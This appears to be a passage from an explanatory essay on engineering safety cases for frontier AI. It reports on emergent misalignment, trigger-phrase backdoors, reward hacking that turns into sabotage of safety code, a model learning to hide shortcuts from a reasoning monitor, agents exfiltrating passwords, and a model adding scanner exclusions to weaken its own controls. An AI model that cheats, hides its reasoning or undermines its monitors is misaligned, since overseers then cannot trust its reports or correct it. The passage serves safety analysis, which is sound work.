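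The pedestrian detector's range can be calculated, but no similar calculation gives the score at which a language model becomes too good at hiding what it has done. DeepMind described some of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

A safety case could instead start from a tolerable probability of disaster, as engineers do for aircraft. Barrett and colleagues give one in a billion as a typical order of magnitude for systems that can cause severe harm. To be 95% confident that the probability of failure per task is below that limit, a tester would need about three billion tasks without a failure, because zero failures in n independent trials gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. The tasks would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way whether or not it was being tested.

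Risk assessment has a further problem when the possible outcomes include human extinction. Engineers usually combine a harm's probability with its severity. If they treat the severity as infinite, even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk, and they can't rank one design above another. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer keeps adding protections until the cost of another is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This helps the developer choose between protections, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

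More broadly, they criticize most safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for concentrating on the decision to deploy a finished model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests are only part of the evidence. A comparable case for an AI model would cover its training data, training methods, release and use until retirement.

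One of their examples shows why the earlier decisions matter. A model may learn about dangerous weapons from its training data. The developer can't remove every relevant passage, so they train the model to refuse harmful requests, using human ratings of its answers. But this training can also make the model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The safeguard then creates a new problem, as SMIRK's monitor did when it rejected the road worker. A safety case that starts with the finished model may record the sycophancy without connecting it to the decision that caused it.

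Feakins and colleagues also sketch a safety argument. Its goal is to show that a frontier AI system has no catastrophic impact. One branch addresses CBRN capabilities and the other addresses deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Each branch covers development, deployment and the period afterwards. The two dangers are only examples, so a full version would need more branches and an argument that nothing is missing, as Google's categories do.

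Supporters of the existing approach can answer some of this. Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that safety cases could help companies and governments decide whether a system is safe enough, but acknowledged that much work remained before such cases could substantially inform decisions. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argued similarly in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), and added that safety cases would help companies keep their existing public safety commitments. On this view, an incomplete case is still useful because it sets out claims that outsiders can challenge, and the review of DeepMind's case is good evidence for that.

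Buhl and colleagues discuss the rest of a system's life. Hilton and colleagues mention steps during development, including a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues find the discussion too brief and object that separate cases for each stage could miss how the stages affect each other.

There is also good reason to put most weight on the finished model, because AI developers often can't predict what a change in the training data will do and have to test the result. An engine designer, by contrast, can predict from physics what a thicker blade will do. The comparison with engines still supports keeping evidence from development, but that evidence will justify less confidence in an AI model than in an engine.

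### Training that changes more than its target

Betley, Tan and colleagues showed how unpredictable such changes can be in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. Because the questions were hand-picked, the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would give misaligned answers in ordinary use.

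Two variations are important for a safety case. In one, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it did not become broadly misaligned. A reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful training set from the harmless one. In the other, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its other answers were also misaligned only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

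Later studies found the effect in other settings. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced it by training models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical, financial and sports advice. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025) taught a model about possible cheats, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat on the tasks and also began to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared.

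After further training, a developer can't assume that only the targeted behaviour has changed. If a model is trained on code examples, a trace link from them to a programming requirement would be accurate, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to retest the model's medical advice, which may also have changed. A refinement proof would rule out such unexpected changes, but training doesn't produce one.

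DeepMind's argument partly avoids this problem because it already allows for a misaligned model. Training that gives the model worse goals doesn't affect either premise unless it also improves stealth or awareness. This is a considerable advantage of arguing from a model's abilities. Evidence about its tendencies could go out of date with further training, even if that training added no new ability. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes DeepMind's later work on tendencies, which includes simulated tasks and opportunities for sabotage based on the company's own research code.

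Training can also weaken the oversight that the first premise depends on. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

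*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report for a run in which a penalty had access to the model's reasoning. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. Google examined an existing small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

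Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, on the same number of tasks, to match the 26% rise. The shortcuts mentioned in its written reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, while the unmentioned ones would rise from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the written reasoning would conclude that the model was cheating slightly less, when it was cheating more.

In the terms used for Warsaw, the monitor's abstraction mapping treats "the reasoning mentions no shortcut" as "the model took no shortcut". The penalty made that mapping less accurate without changing the monitor. A safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning therefore needs to require that no reward or penalty in training depends on what the reasoning contains. Google has adopted a rule against penalising the reasoning. The accident shows that a developer also has to check that the training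 software follows such a rule.

### Analysing the system around the model

Engineers can design and inspect the software and human procedures around a model, even if they can't interpret the network inside it. STPA suits the analysis of these surroundings because it starts with who controls what. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA and another safety method to products that generate images from text. It examines data preparation, the combination of several models and the use of the product, and identifies hazards in the interactions between models, users and development teams. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a scenario in which a company uses an AI agent internally, and identifies causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. Neither study shows that its list of hazards or causes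 is complete.

Barrett and colleagues drew a similar model for DeepMind's case and found eleven components, only one of which is the trained network. Others assemble the network's prompts, store its memory, run its tools, limit its permissions, record its actions and raise alarms. The developer who assigns a task and the reviewer who approves the result are also components. DeepMind's tests mainly examined the network.

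The four kinds of unsafe control action apply to these components as they did to the autobrake. Suppose a security team can revoke an agent's passwords and access keys:

- The team does not revoke them while the agent is copying secret files.
- It revokes them halfway through a database repair, which leaves a hospital's records unavailable.
- It revokes them only after the agent has sent the files to an outside server.
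- It restores them before anyone has removed the program that the agent left behind.

Analysts can turn each of these into a requirement without knowing why the agent acted as it did. Some of these requirements hold whatever the network does. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a researcher tests an agent in a supposedly isolated environment, but gives it a powerful account and an open internet connection. The agent finds passwords and sends them out. If the environment contains no real passwords and has no outside connection, the agent can't cause harm by this route, even after retraining. The isolation has to withstand a skilled attacker, but engineers know how to examine that.

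This strategy is less effective when the dangerous action is also the useful one. In another scenario, a coding assistant changes the settings of a cloud service, the automatic checks pass, and a reviewer approves the change. The new settings cause a widespread outage under normal variation in traffic. The company can't forbid the assistant from changing settings, because that is its job. Safety depends on whether the assistant proposes good changes and whether the reviewer recognises bad ones. An STPA analyst can list both questions, but has to answer the first with tests, because the assistant, unlike the BSCU, has no written logic to read.

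The analyst also can't list every command in advance, because an agent with access to a computer's command line can type any text, whereas a train door controller has only two commands. The analyst can instead group commands by effect, such as reading a file, changing a file or sending data outside. The software that runs the agent's tools then has to assign every command to the right group, including commands whose effect is disguised. This assignment is another abstraction mapping, but engineers write it themselves and can test it.

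A model may also help to build its own controls. If it writes code for the company's security tools, it could add a rule that makes a scanner skip certain files, and a later model could exploit the gap. The handbook's example contains no such loop, because the autobrake couldn't rewrite the instruments that the crew used to monitor it. An analyst can include this loop by drawing an arrow from the model to its monitors, and can then require people to review any change to the monitors separately. But the reviewers warn that AI may produce more code than people can realistically check.

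A company that runs many copies of a model may give each copy access only to what its task requires, so that none can do much damage alone. If the copies can exchange messages or write to shared files, their combined access might approach that of an administrator who controls the whole network. An analyst who represents the model as a single box with a single set of permissions would miss this.
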